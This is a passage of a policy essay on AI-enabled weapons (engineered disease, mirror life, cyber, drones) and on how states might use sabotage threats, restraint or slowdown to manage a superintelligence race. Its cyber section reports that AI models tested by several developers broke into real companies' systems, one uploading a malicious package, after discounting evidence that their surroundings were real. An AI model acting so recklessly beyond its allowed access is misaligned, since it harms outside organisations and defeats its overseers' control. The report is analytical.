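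In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a human-caused outbreak after seeing the results, and that the generalists had predicted those results better than the experts. The forecasters thought the risk of an outbreak would roughly double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. So good answers on a written test do not translate directly into the ability to make a weapon, though the models in that trial are now well out of date.

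DNA-synthesis screening is attractive because it acts at a physical step, so it works whichever AI model a customer used. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. Screening depends on wide coverage, because a buyer can look for a company or a country that doesn't screen. Machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA would weaken it further. Bostrom therefore suggests that a few closely monitored providers should offer synthesis as a service and that private individuals should not be able to buy the machines.

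Safeguards on AI models do not last as long. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users, and correct weaknesses as people find them. None of this works once the weights are public, because users can remove the refusals and the developer cannot recall the copies. The California State Assembly posted slides making this point some years ago, when open-weight models were much less capable. The best open-weight models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. The survey's 0.4 per cent figure assumed that the leading models would stay closed, so it overstates what safeguards and screening can achieve once open-weight models have the same abilities.

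Early detection and protective equipment work regardless of who the attacker is or which AI model helped. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days sooner means there are 32 times fewer cases at that point. Good masks, clean indoor air and similar precautions reduce how many people each case infects. If each case would otherwise infect three people, preventing 70 per cent of infections lowers that number to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. If each would infect six, the same precautions lower it to 1.8 and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly. Probably the greatest weakness of this defence is that governments have to buy the equipment in advance and pay for it in years when nothing happens.

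The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons under international law, but it has no inspections to check compliance. National rules can change quickly. In July 2026, the White House approved a new policy on dangerous research to replace one issued only in 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the American health department's emergency-preparedness office.

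### Mirror life, a ban sought in advance

Biologists are also trying to stop one biological threat, mirror life, before anyone can create it. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things use almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) explains that immune systems might fail to control mirror bacteria and that the natural predators of bacteria might not limit their numbers, so they could spread through people, animals, crops and whole ecosystems. Cuéllar and colleagues expect that containment and countermeasures would probably fail, which rules out denial as the main defence.

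In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists, some of whom had tried to create mirror life themselves, warned of these dangers and called for safeguards. The German government's biological safety committee examined their analysis in 2025 and supported its main findings, and the proposal gained hundreds of supporters at meetings in California and Paris. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for work to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already built several basic parts of mirror life, including enzymes that copy mirror-image genetic material (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

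Mirror bacteria are about as favourable a case for a shared ban as one could hope for. No government has the weapon, so none has to give it up. Few would gain from it, because nobody could aim it at one country and spare the rest. Governments would also lose little by abstaining, since the most promising use of mirror bacteria is making mirror-image molecules for medicines, which chemists can already make without them. Negotiations over nuclear weapons, by contrast, began only after the United States had used two bombs, and several states wanted their own.

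Even so, the ban is mostly a set of voluntary commitments, and scientists have not agreed exactly what it should forbid. At a meeting arranged by the UK's Government Office for Science (2025), experts recommended separating research on mirror molecules from research on anything that can reproduce itself. That protects useful medicine, but each improvement in making mirror molecules brings a mirror organism closer. Biologists trying to build ordinary cells from scratch could unintentionally provide the rest of the method. Cuéllar and colleagues add that some scientists may resist a strict limit because it would stop their own research.

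Accounts also differ on how far work on mirror organisms has got. Ireland writes that no group is known to be working on them, while the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) refers to early work towards creating mirror bacteria. The difference may depend on whether research on the parts of such organisms counts.

A ban on mirror bacteria among states would not restrain someone who wanted to end civilisation, and a desperate government might want them as a threat of last resort. For now, the difficulty of making them protects against both. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts the creation of mirror life perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that $500 million to $1 billion, possibly with help from AI, could bring it closer. Much of that money would pay for laboratory work, so the cost should fall far more slowly than 13-fold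 a year, but automated laboratories could speed up the decline.

The time could be used to turn promises into rules. NTI proposes that funders require a risk assessment with every relevant application and that international bodies write down the norm against creating mirror life. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026) recommends that the United States first seek agreement with the other scientific powers, especially China. An agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, and RAND considers secrecy infeasible and destabilising because the materials and skills exist all over the world. A way to recognise mirror organisms would help enforce any rules, and *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports on a possible method.

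### Cyber weapons

Cyber defenders, unlike doctors, can remove the weakness itself. Intruders usually exploit a flaw in a program, and attacks through that flaw stop working once the program's maker issues a correction, called a patch, and users install it. AI that is good at finding flaws helps both sides, but it may help attackers first. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it at once, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and get it onto every machine.

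In the long run, AI could favour the defence. A software maker can use AI to search its code for flaws before selling it, and has to fix each flaw only once. An attacker with an equally good model would then find little that the maker had missed. This depends on makers removing flaws faster than they add new ones, and AI is now writing a great deal of new code.

One way to shorten the dangerous period is to give defenders a new model before everyone else. Suppose they get it six months early and all the patches are ready on the first day. If the number of unpatched office computers halves every month, fewer than 2 per cent are still exposed when the model becomes public. Industrial equipment takes longer to patch, because its owners may have to shut down a plant to update it. If the number of unpatched machines halves only once a year, 71 per cent are still exposed. Power and water systems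 therefore need other protection too, such as separation from the internet and the ability to run by hand. The head start also can't last longer than the developer's lead over rivals who might release a similar model without giving defenders early access.

In 2026, AI systems broke into real organisations without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.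 Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Better isolation of the test machines would have prevented these intrusions, but threatening Anthropic with retaliation would not have, since nobody there had decided to carry them out. The incidents also add to the problem of attribution, because if a model got into a military network in the same way during a crisis, the victim might reasonably conclude that a rival government had ordered it. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping full records of their tests and telling the victim quickly, though a frightened government may not believe them.

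Another approach is to keep dangerous skills out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which doubled its failure rate, but its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. The removal probably had a limited effect because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which no company wants to remove.

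Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone with suitable computers can now try to train the missing material back in. Removing material could still be worthwhile, because it makes misuse harder for people who lack the expertise to restore it. It might also work better for biology, where a dangerous project depends more on specialised facts. The Kimi result is a reason not to rely on removal as the main protection once a model's weights are public.

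### Autonomous drones

The software that flies drones can become cheap, and it replaces trained pilots, the scarcest part of a large attack. One person who could fly one drone might then launch hundreds. Falling AI prices cannot make the drones themselves almost free, because they still need motors, batteries and explosives.

The costs also favour the attacker because the defender has to protect every place the attacker might choose. If a drone costs $2,000 and an interceptor that can stop it costs $3,000, protecting 100 places, each against a surprise attack by 50 drones, takes 5,000 interceptors and $15 million. The attacker spends $100,000 on 50 drones. By this measure, drones are offence-dominant, meaning that attacking is cheaper than defending. Defences that can stop many drones for little more than the cost of electricity, or that can move quickly between targets, would narrow the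 gap.

Drone attacks are difficult to attribute because a drone that finds its own target may not need a radio link that investigators could trace to an operator. Investigators can use wreckage to identify who made the parts, but this does little to identify the attacker if anyone can buy them. Governments could require sellers of the more capable drones to keep records of their customers, and could tightly control explosives. These measures would be more useful against a small group than against a state with its own factories.

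Attempts at a shared ban have made little progress. A United Nations expert group spent three years on the subject and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the UN transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted governments to begin negotiating binding rules before the end of the year. In a joint appeal with the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross, reported in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, he said that a race towards greater autonomy was well under way.

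At the decisive conference, held in Geneva in November, Brazil and six other countries proposed starting negotiations, and most countries supported work towards a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The conference met under a convention that 128 countries have ratified and that works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the outcome to Russia's refusal to allow formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States.

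Unlike mirror life, autonomous drones can be aimed, and states already see military value in them, so a government that gives them up while its rival does not is worse off. They are also spreading during the talks. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as already a reality, while activists quoted by ABC News say that armies have used drones that choose their own targets in some cases but not yet widely. Such use may become widespread during two more years of talks.

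A treaty would not directly bind terrorist groups either, but it could limit the number of finished systems they could steal or buy and discourage companies from selling the software. If a treaty comes too late to do this, protection will depend mainly on cheap defences and on controls over explosives.

### What could hold each weapon in check

The durations below are rough judgements, and they assume that AI continues to improve quickly.

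| Class of weapon | Who can use it | What could hold it in check | How long that is likely to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered diseases | States and skilled groups now; less skilled people if AI and automated laboratories replace expertise | DNA-synthesis screening, model safeguards, early detection, protective equipment | Model safeguards: months to a few years, until open-weight models catch up. Screening: until buyers can easily avoid it. Detection and equipment: as long as governments pay for them |
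| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet; at first probably only a well-funded laboratory | Refusal to fund or create them, and limits on the research that would make them possible | Perhaps 10 to 30 years, or less with heavy investment or fast automation |
| Cyber weapons | States, criminals and individuals with capable models; AI systems by accident | Fast patching, early access for defenders, isolation of vital systems | Attackers may lead for months against software that updates quickly, and for years against industrial equipment |
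| Autonomous drones | States now; armed groups as software and parts spread | Cheap interceptors, sales records, control of explosives | Each defence may work only until attackers change their designs; no treaty is likely before 2028 |

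## Choosing between threats of sabotage and mutual restraint

A race for superintelligence could start a war before anyone has built a new weapon. In Powell's model, a state attacks when it is about to lose more power than its rival can compensate it for. A government that expects the winner of the race to gain a decisive strategic advantage expects the largest possible loss of power if a rival wins. Analysts have proposed two main ways to keep such a race peaceful. In one, each state threatens to sabotage any project that might leave it at another state's mercy. In the other, the leading state tries to convince its rivals that they can accept its lead.

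### How mutual sabotage would work

The sabotage plan is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. That September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the reasoning and answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

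Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could design and field new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even defeat nuclear deterrence. An American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. A state would most plausibly get that far ahead through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself and a lead of a few months becomes enormous. People could also lose control of the AI during the recursion, which would threaten the developer's allies as much as its enemies. Powerful states will therefore want to stop such a project. Hendrycks and Khoja think these states can, because the leading models need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily.

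The response would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on its rival's projects, as states already do. If it found a dangerous one, it could secretly spoil a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, then hit the building or its power supply with missiles. As a last step, it would threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

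Several measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. States would discuss in advance which projects would provoke which response, and would open their data centres to inspection. They would build the data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and would not protect them so heavily that sabotage became impossible. Leaving data centres vulnerable resembles the Cold War idea of leaving cities exposed. But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before its rival had harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

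In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the prediction that MAIM will slow AI development into three claims, assuming the United States leads. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, which Delaney thinks is about 70 per cent likely. The second is that China would then carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months (60 per cent), and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 per cent that the prediction is correct. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are about right, a dangerous confrontation is roughly two-thirds as likely as success.

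### Seeing the danger in time

A state that wants to stop an intelligence recursion has to know when one is close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, gives four reasons why this may be hard. First, outsiders can count chips and data centres but cannot see a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Second, a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Third, progress is spread over many sites, and the United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models. Fourth, spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its methods, so the rival has a strong reason to hide its work or plant false information.

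Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms, because dangerous moments are rare. Suppose a rival is near the threshold 5 per cent of the time, and intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those cases and 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 assessments, the rival would be near the threshold 50 times, and the agencies would catch 45. They would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950 assessments, so only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, would be true.

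Even if the agencies never missed a real case, the share of alarms that were true would rise only to 34 per cent. Cutting the rate of false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent would raise it to 83 per cent. Requiring a second source to confirm the first would raise it to 81 per cent if both were equally good and made their mistakes independently. But the agencies would then miss 19 per cent of real cases instead of 10, and the second source would add little if both relied on the same satellite pictures of chip deliveries.

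The chance of a false alarm also grows with repeated reviews. If the agencies review a harmless rival every three months and their errors are independent, they have a 34 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year and an 88 per cent chance in five years. If two states are watching each other, at least one will almost certainly raise a false alarm within five years.

Whether a 32 per cent chance justifies an attack depends on how much harm the attack would do. If the attack were certain to stop the project, it would make sense only if domination by the rival would be more than about three times as bad as the attack's consequences. If sabotage works half the time, domination has to be more than about six times as bad. Weak evidence could justify a minor cyberattack, but a missile strike that might lead to nuclear war could be justified only if leaders thought the alternative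 was close to extinction. This is a good argument for MAIM's escalation ladder, as long as the lower steps do not lead quickly to the higher ones.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve it. The arithmetic supports them on inspections, which are most useful for showing that a suspicious project is harmless. It is less clear how states would come to accept them. MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs the inspections to detect. The state could threaten other targets instead, but other states would have good reason to resist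 blackmail on that scale.

The two sides also disagree about how much time there would be to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval between a recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough. AI Frontiers treats an interval of days or less as a serious possibility. If both governments feared the shorter interval, Schelling's loop of mutual fear would apply to data centres as well as missiles.

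### Where the line would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare this to slicing a salami. A state could go a little further each month without ever taking a step that looked worth a war. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude was already leading some of the company's AI research in August 2026 but did none of it entirely alone. A government that had drawn its line at "fully autonomous" research would have had no reason to act then, and it could not have known how soon it would have one.

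Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without precise lines. American generals have said that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. If a state crosses the line by mistake, a rival can warn it with a small act of sabotage.

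This is a fair reply to the demand for an exact threshold. However, both sides would notice a blackout, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about how much of a laboratory's research AI was doing. Using sabotage as a message also conflicts with another part of MAIM's defence. Wildeford and Delaney object that it may be hard to tell who is behind an attack by AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need anyone to know, because the damage slows the project whoever caused it. But a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug will not learn that it has crossed anyone's line, and one that blames the wrong country will start a quarrel with a bystander.

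MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An earlier line would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond. But states would give up some of the benefits of AI long before anyone was sure of the danger, and a state is less likely to risk war over a chip factory than over a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for earlier lines, but only once inspections are in place.

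### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it. According to MIRI, the computer worm Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium-enrichment plant, affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it might have affected. AI developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and go back to an earlier version. In two series of exercises in which players acted as governments, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly. Missile attacks would also have limits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

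Hendrycks and Khoja think the targets are still vulnerable enough for sabotage to be useful. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years, and moving data centres underground or spreading the work over many sites would be slow and expensive for the leader. They say sabotage would therefore help even against a state that kept racing anyway, because that state would have to spend on protection what it could have spent on research.

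The right standard for judging sabotage may be whether it delays the leader by more than the leader's lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. On that estimate, sabotage that set American developers back six months would bring the two countries level, even if every data centre was running again a year later. A MAIM co-author, commenting on their article, counts model theft as a kind of sabotage for the same reason, since it also narrows the gap. But the leader could retaliate with its own sabotage, which might slow both programmes by similar amounts and leave the gap unchanged.

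Delay alone may not deter anyone from trying. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr wrote in a RAND commentary soon after the proposal appeared that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose that a state values winning the race at 100 and spends 10 on its project. If sabotage fails half the time, the state can expect to gain 40 by racing. Sabotage would have to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time to make racing pointless. MIRI calls this deterrence by denial, and it fails here because sabotage does not succeed often enough. If the rival also threatened wider retaliation that would inflict a loss of 60, the state could expect to lose 20 by racing, even if sabotage still failed half the time. This deterrence by punishment is more effective here but also much more likely to end in a general war.

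Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept that a state expecting sabotage would race regardless of the consequences. They would have threats target the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, so that a state could continue safer AI research instead of abandoning AI altogether. Observers would then have to tell safe research from dangerous research, which brings back the problem of false alarms.

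### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and that American leaders might therefore treat a Chinese threat of sabotage as a bluff. The United States could strengthen that belief by promising massive retaliation in advance and hiding the state of its AI projects. They mention this as a possible alternative to accepting MAIM, but admit it is risky.

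Delaney notes that starting with small attacks could make a threat more believable, because China would not have to go straight from warnings to missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that opinions about what is normal will change. Governments now regard AI training as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous, but most people in 1930 would have found mutually assured destruction absurd. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is aggressive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that its rivals would be acting in self-defence.

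The critics' most serious worry is that these threats would make a crisis more dangerous. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other's research with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the temptation to attack comes from superintelligence itself, and that MAIM is meant to make that temptation more orderly. They are right that abandoning the doctrine would not remove the temptation. But a declared policy of sabotage also leads armed forces to plan attacks, buy the means to carry them out and look for targets, and it leads the rival to expect attacks. If AI advances more slowly than MAIM's proponents expect, these preparations will have created a new danger.

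### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sets out three ways a country can avert an attack on its AI projects. It can protect them, which may include disabling an attacker's weapons first. It can threaten retaliation. Or it can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being open about its plans.

Protection, retaliation, and reassurance each have a drawback. A country has to pay for protection in advance, and an attacker can still target whatever the country left exposed. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing the AI race, since it would gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to cripple the leader's. Reassurance is hard for a country with a bad reputation, because people tend to notice actions that confirm their suspicions.

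The three aims also conflict with each other. MAIM recommends that a country leave its data centres exposed to reassure a rival, which it cannot do while fully protecting them. Sharing technology may make the rival less hostile but more capable of attacking. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one aim without harming the others. The best example is the ability to identify who carried out a secret attack. Spare capacity is another, because a second data centre makes sabotage less worthwhile without threatening anyone.

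He also questions whether China would want to attack at all. It might be content to let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy work China hoped to benefit from. American officials could encourage this attitude by not exaggerating the military advantages of AGI, though companies seeking investment have good reasons to exaggerate them.

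### Making a promise of restraint believable

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. The paper claims only that this strategy deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best. The strategy is meant to protect the United States from a preventive attack, so a government could adopt it without any goodwill towards China.

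Any government can claim to have peaceful intentions, so the leader's rivals look for costly signals, actions that would be too expensive for a government that did not mean what it said. Costs that are the same whatever the government does later, such as money spent on research into making AI obey rules, do not work well here. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 50 to the leader, and that crushing its rivals afterwards would be worth another 100 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 50 to calm its rivals, while an aggressive one would spend up to 150. The aggressive government would therefore match anything the restrained one spent, and the rivals could not tell them apart.

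Other measures hurt a government only if it breaks its word, which Patell and Guest call tying hands. The president could make a public promise, and Congress could pass a law requiring the president to consult it before a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant conflict as one that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might not meet either condition. Congress could also close loopholes that let a president keep secret operations from most of its members.

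With the numbers above, an aggressive government would keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it were more than 100. The penalty from public anger would probably be much smaller. American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it, and foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them.

A deposit could provide a larger penalty. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked its rivals, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States would benefit from the chips for as long as it kept its promise. If it instead deposited money that would be returned on a fixed date, rivals would only learn when it would be free to attack. But the chips would have to be worth more than the gains from an attack,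 and a country with overwhelming force might take them back. Its best chance of doing so would be to strike the host and the rival at the same moment, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

The strongest promises, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, would remove the option to attack. Developers could build AI systems that lack the skills to design devastating new weapons or that refuse to use them against other countries. Engineers might also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. If they worked and rivals could confirm it, the rivals would no longer have to guess at American intentions.

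Neither condition is close to holding. People still find ways to make AI systems do what their developers forbade. A rival would have to confirm that every known system had the safeguards and that no secret system lacked them. Ordinary scientific research by a harmless system could produce a weapon. Each system would also have to pass its limits on to the next one it helped to build. If developers made these limits permanent, they might be unable to correct a mistake in them. Controls built into chips could enforce some of the limits, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology is several years away.

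Weaker forms of restraint are possible now. American companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, as Patell and Guest propose. Users might get around such a rule, but if companies had to publish changes to these documents, other countries would at least see if it was removed. The US government could also promise to use secret AI-based weapons only against aggression, though rivals might take the promise as a sign that such weapons were coming and be alarmed rather than reassured.

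### Why a large lead strains every promise

All these methods face two problems. The power shift problem is that penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a state that has become far stronger. If AI multiplied the American economy tenfold, a deposit would have to grow with it to remain a deterrent. The type shift problem is that the people in charge may be replaced or may come to want different things. A president who sincerely promises restraint cannot guarantee that the next one will keep the promise, or even know how it would feel to hold that much power. Continuing diplomacy can reassure rivals only that intentions have not changed so far.

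Hendrycks and Khoja consider these problems decisive because they believe states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. They are probably right if the rival's lead is certain, large and permanent, because nobody could then punish it for breaking a promise.

A rival's actual situation is likely to be less clear. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt that AI can give any state such power, that the United States will get there first, or that the United States would then want to crush it. Suppose it puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 per cent, which makes the overall chance of being crushed 10 per cent. If being crushed would be 15 times as bad as a war that prevented it, attacking makes sense whenever that chance is above 6.7 per cent, so the rival attacks. Even an unreliable American promise can be enough to prevent this war. If it halves the last figure to 20 per cent,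 the overall chance falls to 5 per cent and the rival waits.

Promises may not have to last long. A rival that expects to catch up in three years needs protection only until then. The leading country might also find conquest unattractive. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that makes victory almost certain from one that allows victory with almost no losses. With only the first kind, a war could still divert resources from a booming economy, end profitable trade and leave a few nuclear missiles aimed at American cities.

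The rival's nuclear missiles matter more than any of the promises. While the rival can still retaliate, it does not have to trust the leader's intentions, because the leader has reason to show restraint even if its government changes. If Fearon is right that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack, the rival has good reason to believe a promise of restraint. If AI made nuclear retaliation unreliable, as Pimpale fears, the rival would have to rely mostly on the promise when it was least believable.

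### Restraint with resilience

Mazarr's plan, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines promises with preparations for their failure. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would watch the other's progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, which means protecting data centres, power grids and other vital systems, keeping spares, and training people to carry on during a disruption.

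Mazarr prefers this to MAIM mainly because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and reach different fields at different times. Even a brilliant AI would have to test its discoveries in biology and manufacture what it invented. Neither government would then face a single moment when it had to attack or surrender. Mazarr expects a series of smaller dangers, including malicious attacks and accidents with AI systems, and attacking a rival's data centres would not prevent most of them. The intrusions by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models during security tests in 2026 were accidents of this kind.

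The forecast of gradual progress is also the plan's weakest point. The six-month jump in Claude's share of Anthropic's research work was not obviously gradual, and cyber weapons need little physical production that could slow them down. Mazarr answers that resilience would also help absorb a sudden shock. It would help with a damaged power grid, but much less against a rival that had learned to find every missile submarine.

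*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach but does not depend on a particular forecast. It seeks to help the United States avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. It recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-based weapons as they appear. Better countermeasures reduce what a state loses by coming second, and therefore its reason to attack. RAND has also suggested that, if damaging AI accidents become common, skill in managing them could give a country an advantage. A government that believed this would have less reason to treat coming second as defeat.

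Resilience and MAIM conflict over how data centres should be protected. In Mazarr's view, thick walls and a backup elsewhere make an attack less tempting. Under MAIM, the same protections look like preparation for a bid for dominance and might provoke an attack. Two countries following different strategies in good faith could badly alarm each other, so they would need to tell each other early which strategy they were following.

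### When each choice is better and how it could fail

Threats of sabotage make most sense if one state could suddenly pull far ahead, its rivals could see this coming, and a limited attack could close the gap. These conditions are hard to meet together because a recursion fast enough to justify an attack leaves little time to detect it, while a slower one that is easy to detect may never produce a dominating lead. MAIM is best suited to an intermediate case, in which the recursion takes many months in a few large data centres open to inspection. It would be less suitable if training moved to scattered or hidden sites.

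Restraint is the better choice while leads are short, nuclear forces can survive an attack, and alarms are unreliable. These conditions match the present better than MAIM's do. The best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, the evidence that AI can find every submarine is weak, and neither country inspects the other's laboratories. A mistaken attack is therefore more likely than a justified one, and it could be disastrous. A government that chooses restraint now can still fund inspections and better ways of identifying saboteurs, which would be useful under either strategy. Secret plans for sabotage are harder to combine with a promise not to attack, because their discovery would discredit the promise.

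The case for threatening sabotage would be stronger if a state began a large, fully automated research programme, refused all inspection and made its rivals doubt that they could still retaliate. Limited sabotage might then be less dangerous than waiting, but only if the evidence came from several independent sources and the attacker had already decided where it would stop.

MAIM would be failing if sabotage kept escalating without winning any concessions, or if developers responded to threats by hiding their projects instead of changing them. It would be worse if the time between alarm and attack shrank, particularly if governments began to automate the response. Restraint would be failing if the leader moved its deposited chips home, quietly dropped sovereignty from the rules for its models, or began to speak of permanent dominance. The rival's behaviour might give an earlier warning. If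 it sends more submarines to sea, disperses its missile trucks and allows less time to decide on a launch, it has probably stopped believing the leader's promise of restraint.

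## Agreeing to slow development

Besides promising restraint in how they would use a lead, states could slow the race so that none gets far enough ahead for its rivals to have to rely on such a promise. In Powell's model, a shift in power that causes a war when it happens all at once can pass peacefully in eight smaller steps, if the states have time to strike a new bargain after each. According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, very fast change is likely to increase the risk of both fundamental instability and failure to navigate, so slowing down could help with either.

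Slowing development has drawbacks, such as delaying new medicines. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a quick transition would be safer. The harder problem is that a state that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, applies the idea to two countries that can either develop AGI carefully or accelerate by cutting back on precautions. In its model, one of them is certain to get AGI first, and accelerating improves a country's chances of being first. If either accelerates, both face the same expected harm from accidents, misuse or war.

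Suppose that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances, but a careful country has only a 30 per cent chance against one that accelerates. If the shared cost is 10, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **A accelerates** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

By accelerating, A gets 66 instead of 60 if B is careful, and 50 instead of 34 if B also accelerates. B faces the same choice, so both accelerate and get 50. Signing an agreement would not change this, because each would gain by breaking it.

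Now suppose both governments come to believe that the shared cost is 30:

| | B is careful | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 60, 60 | 14, 46 |
| **A accelerates** | 46, 14 | 30, 30 |

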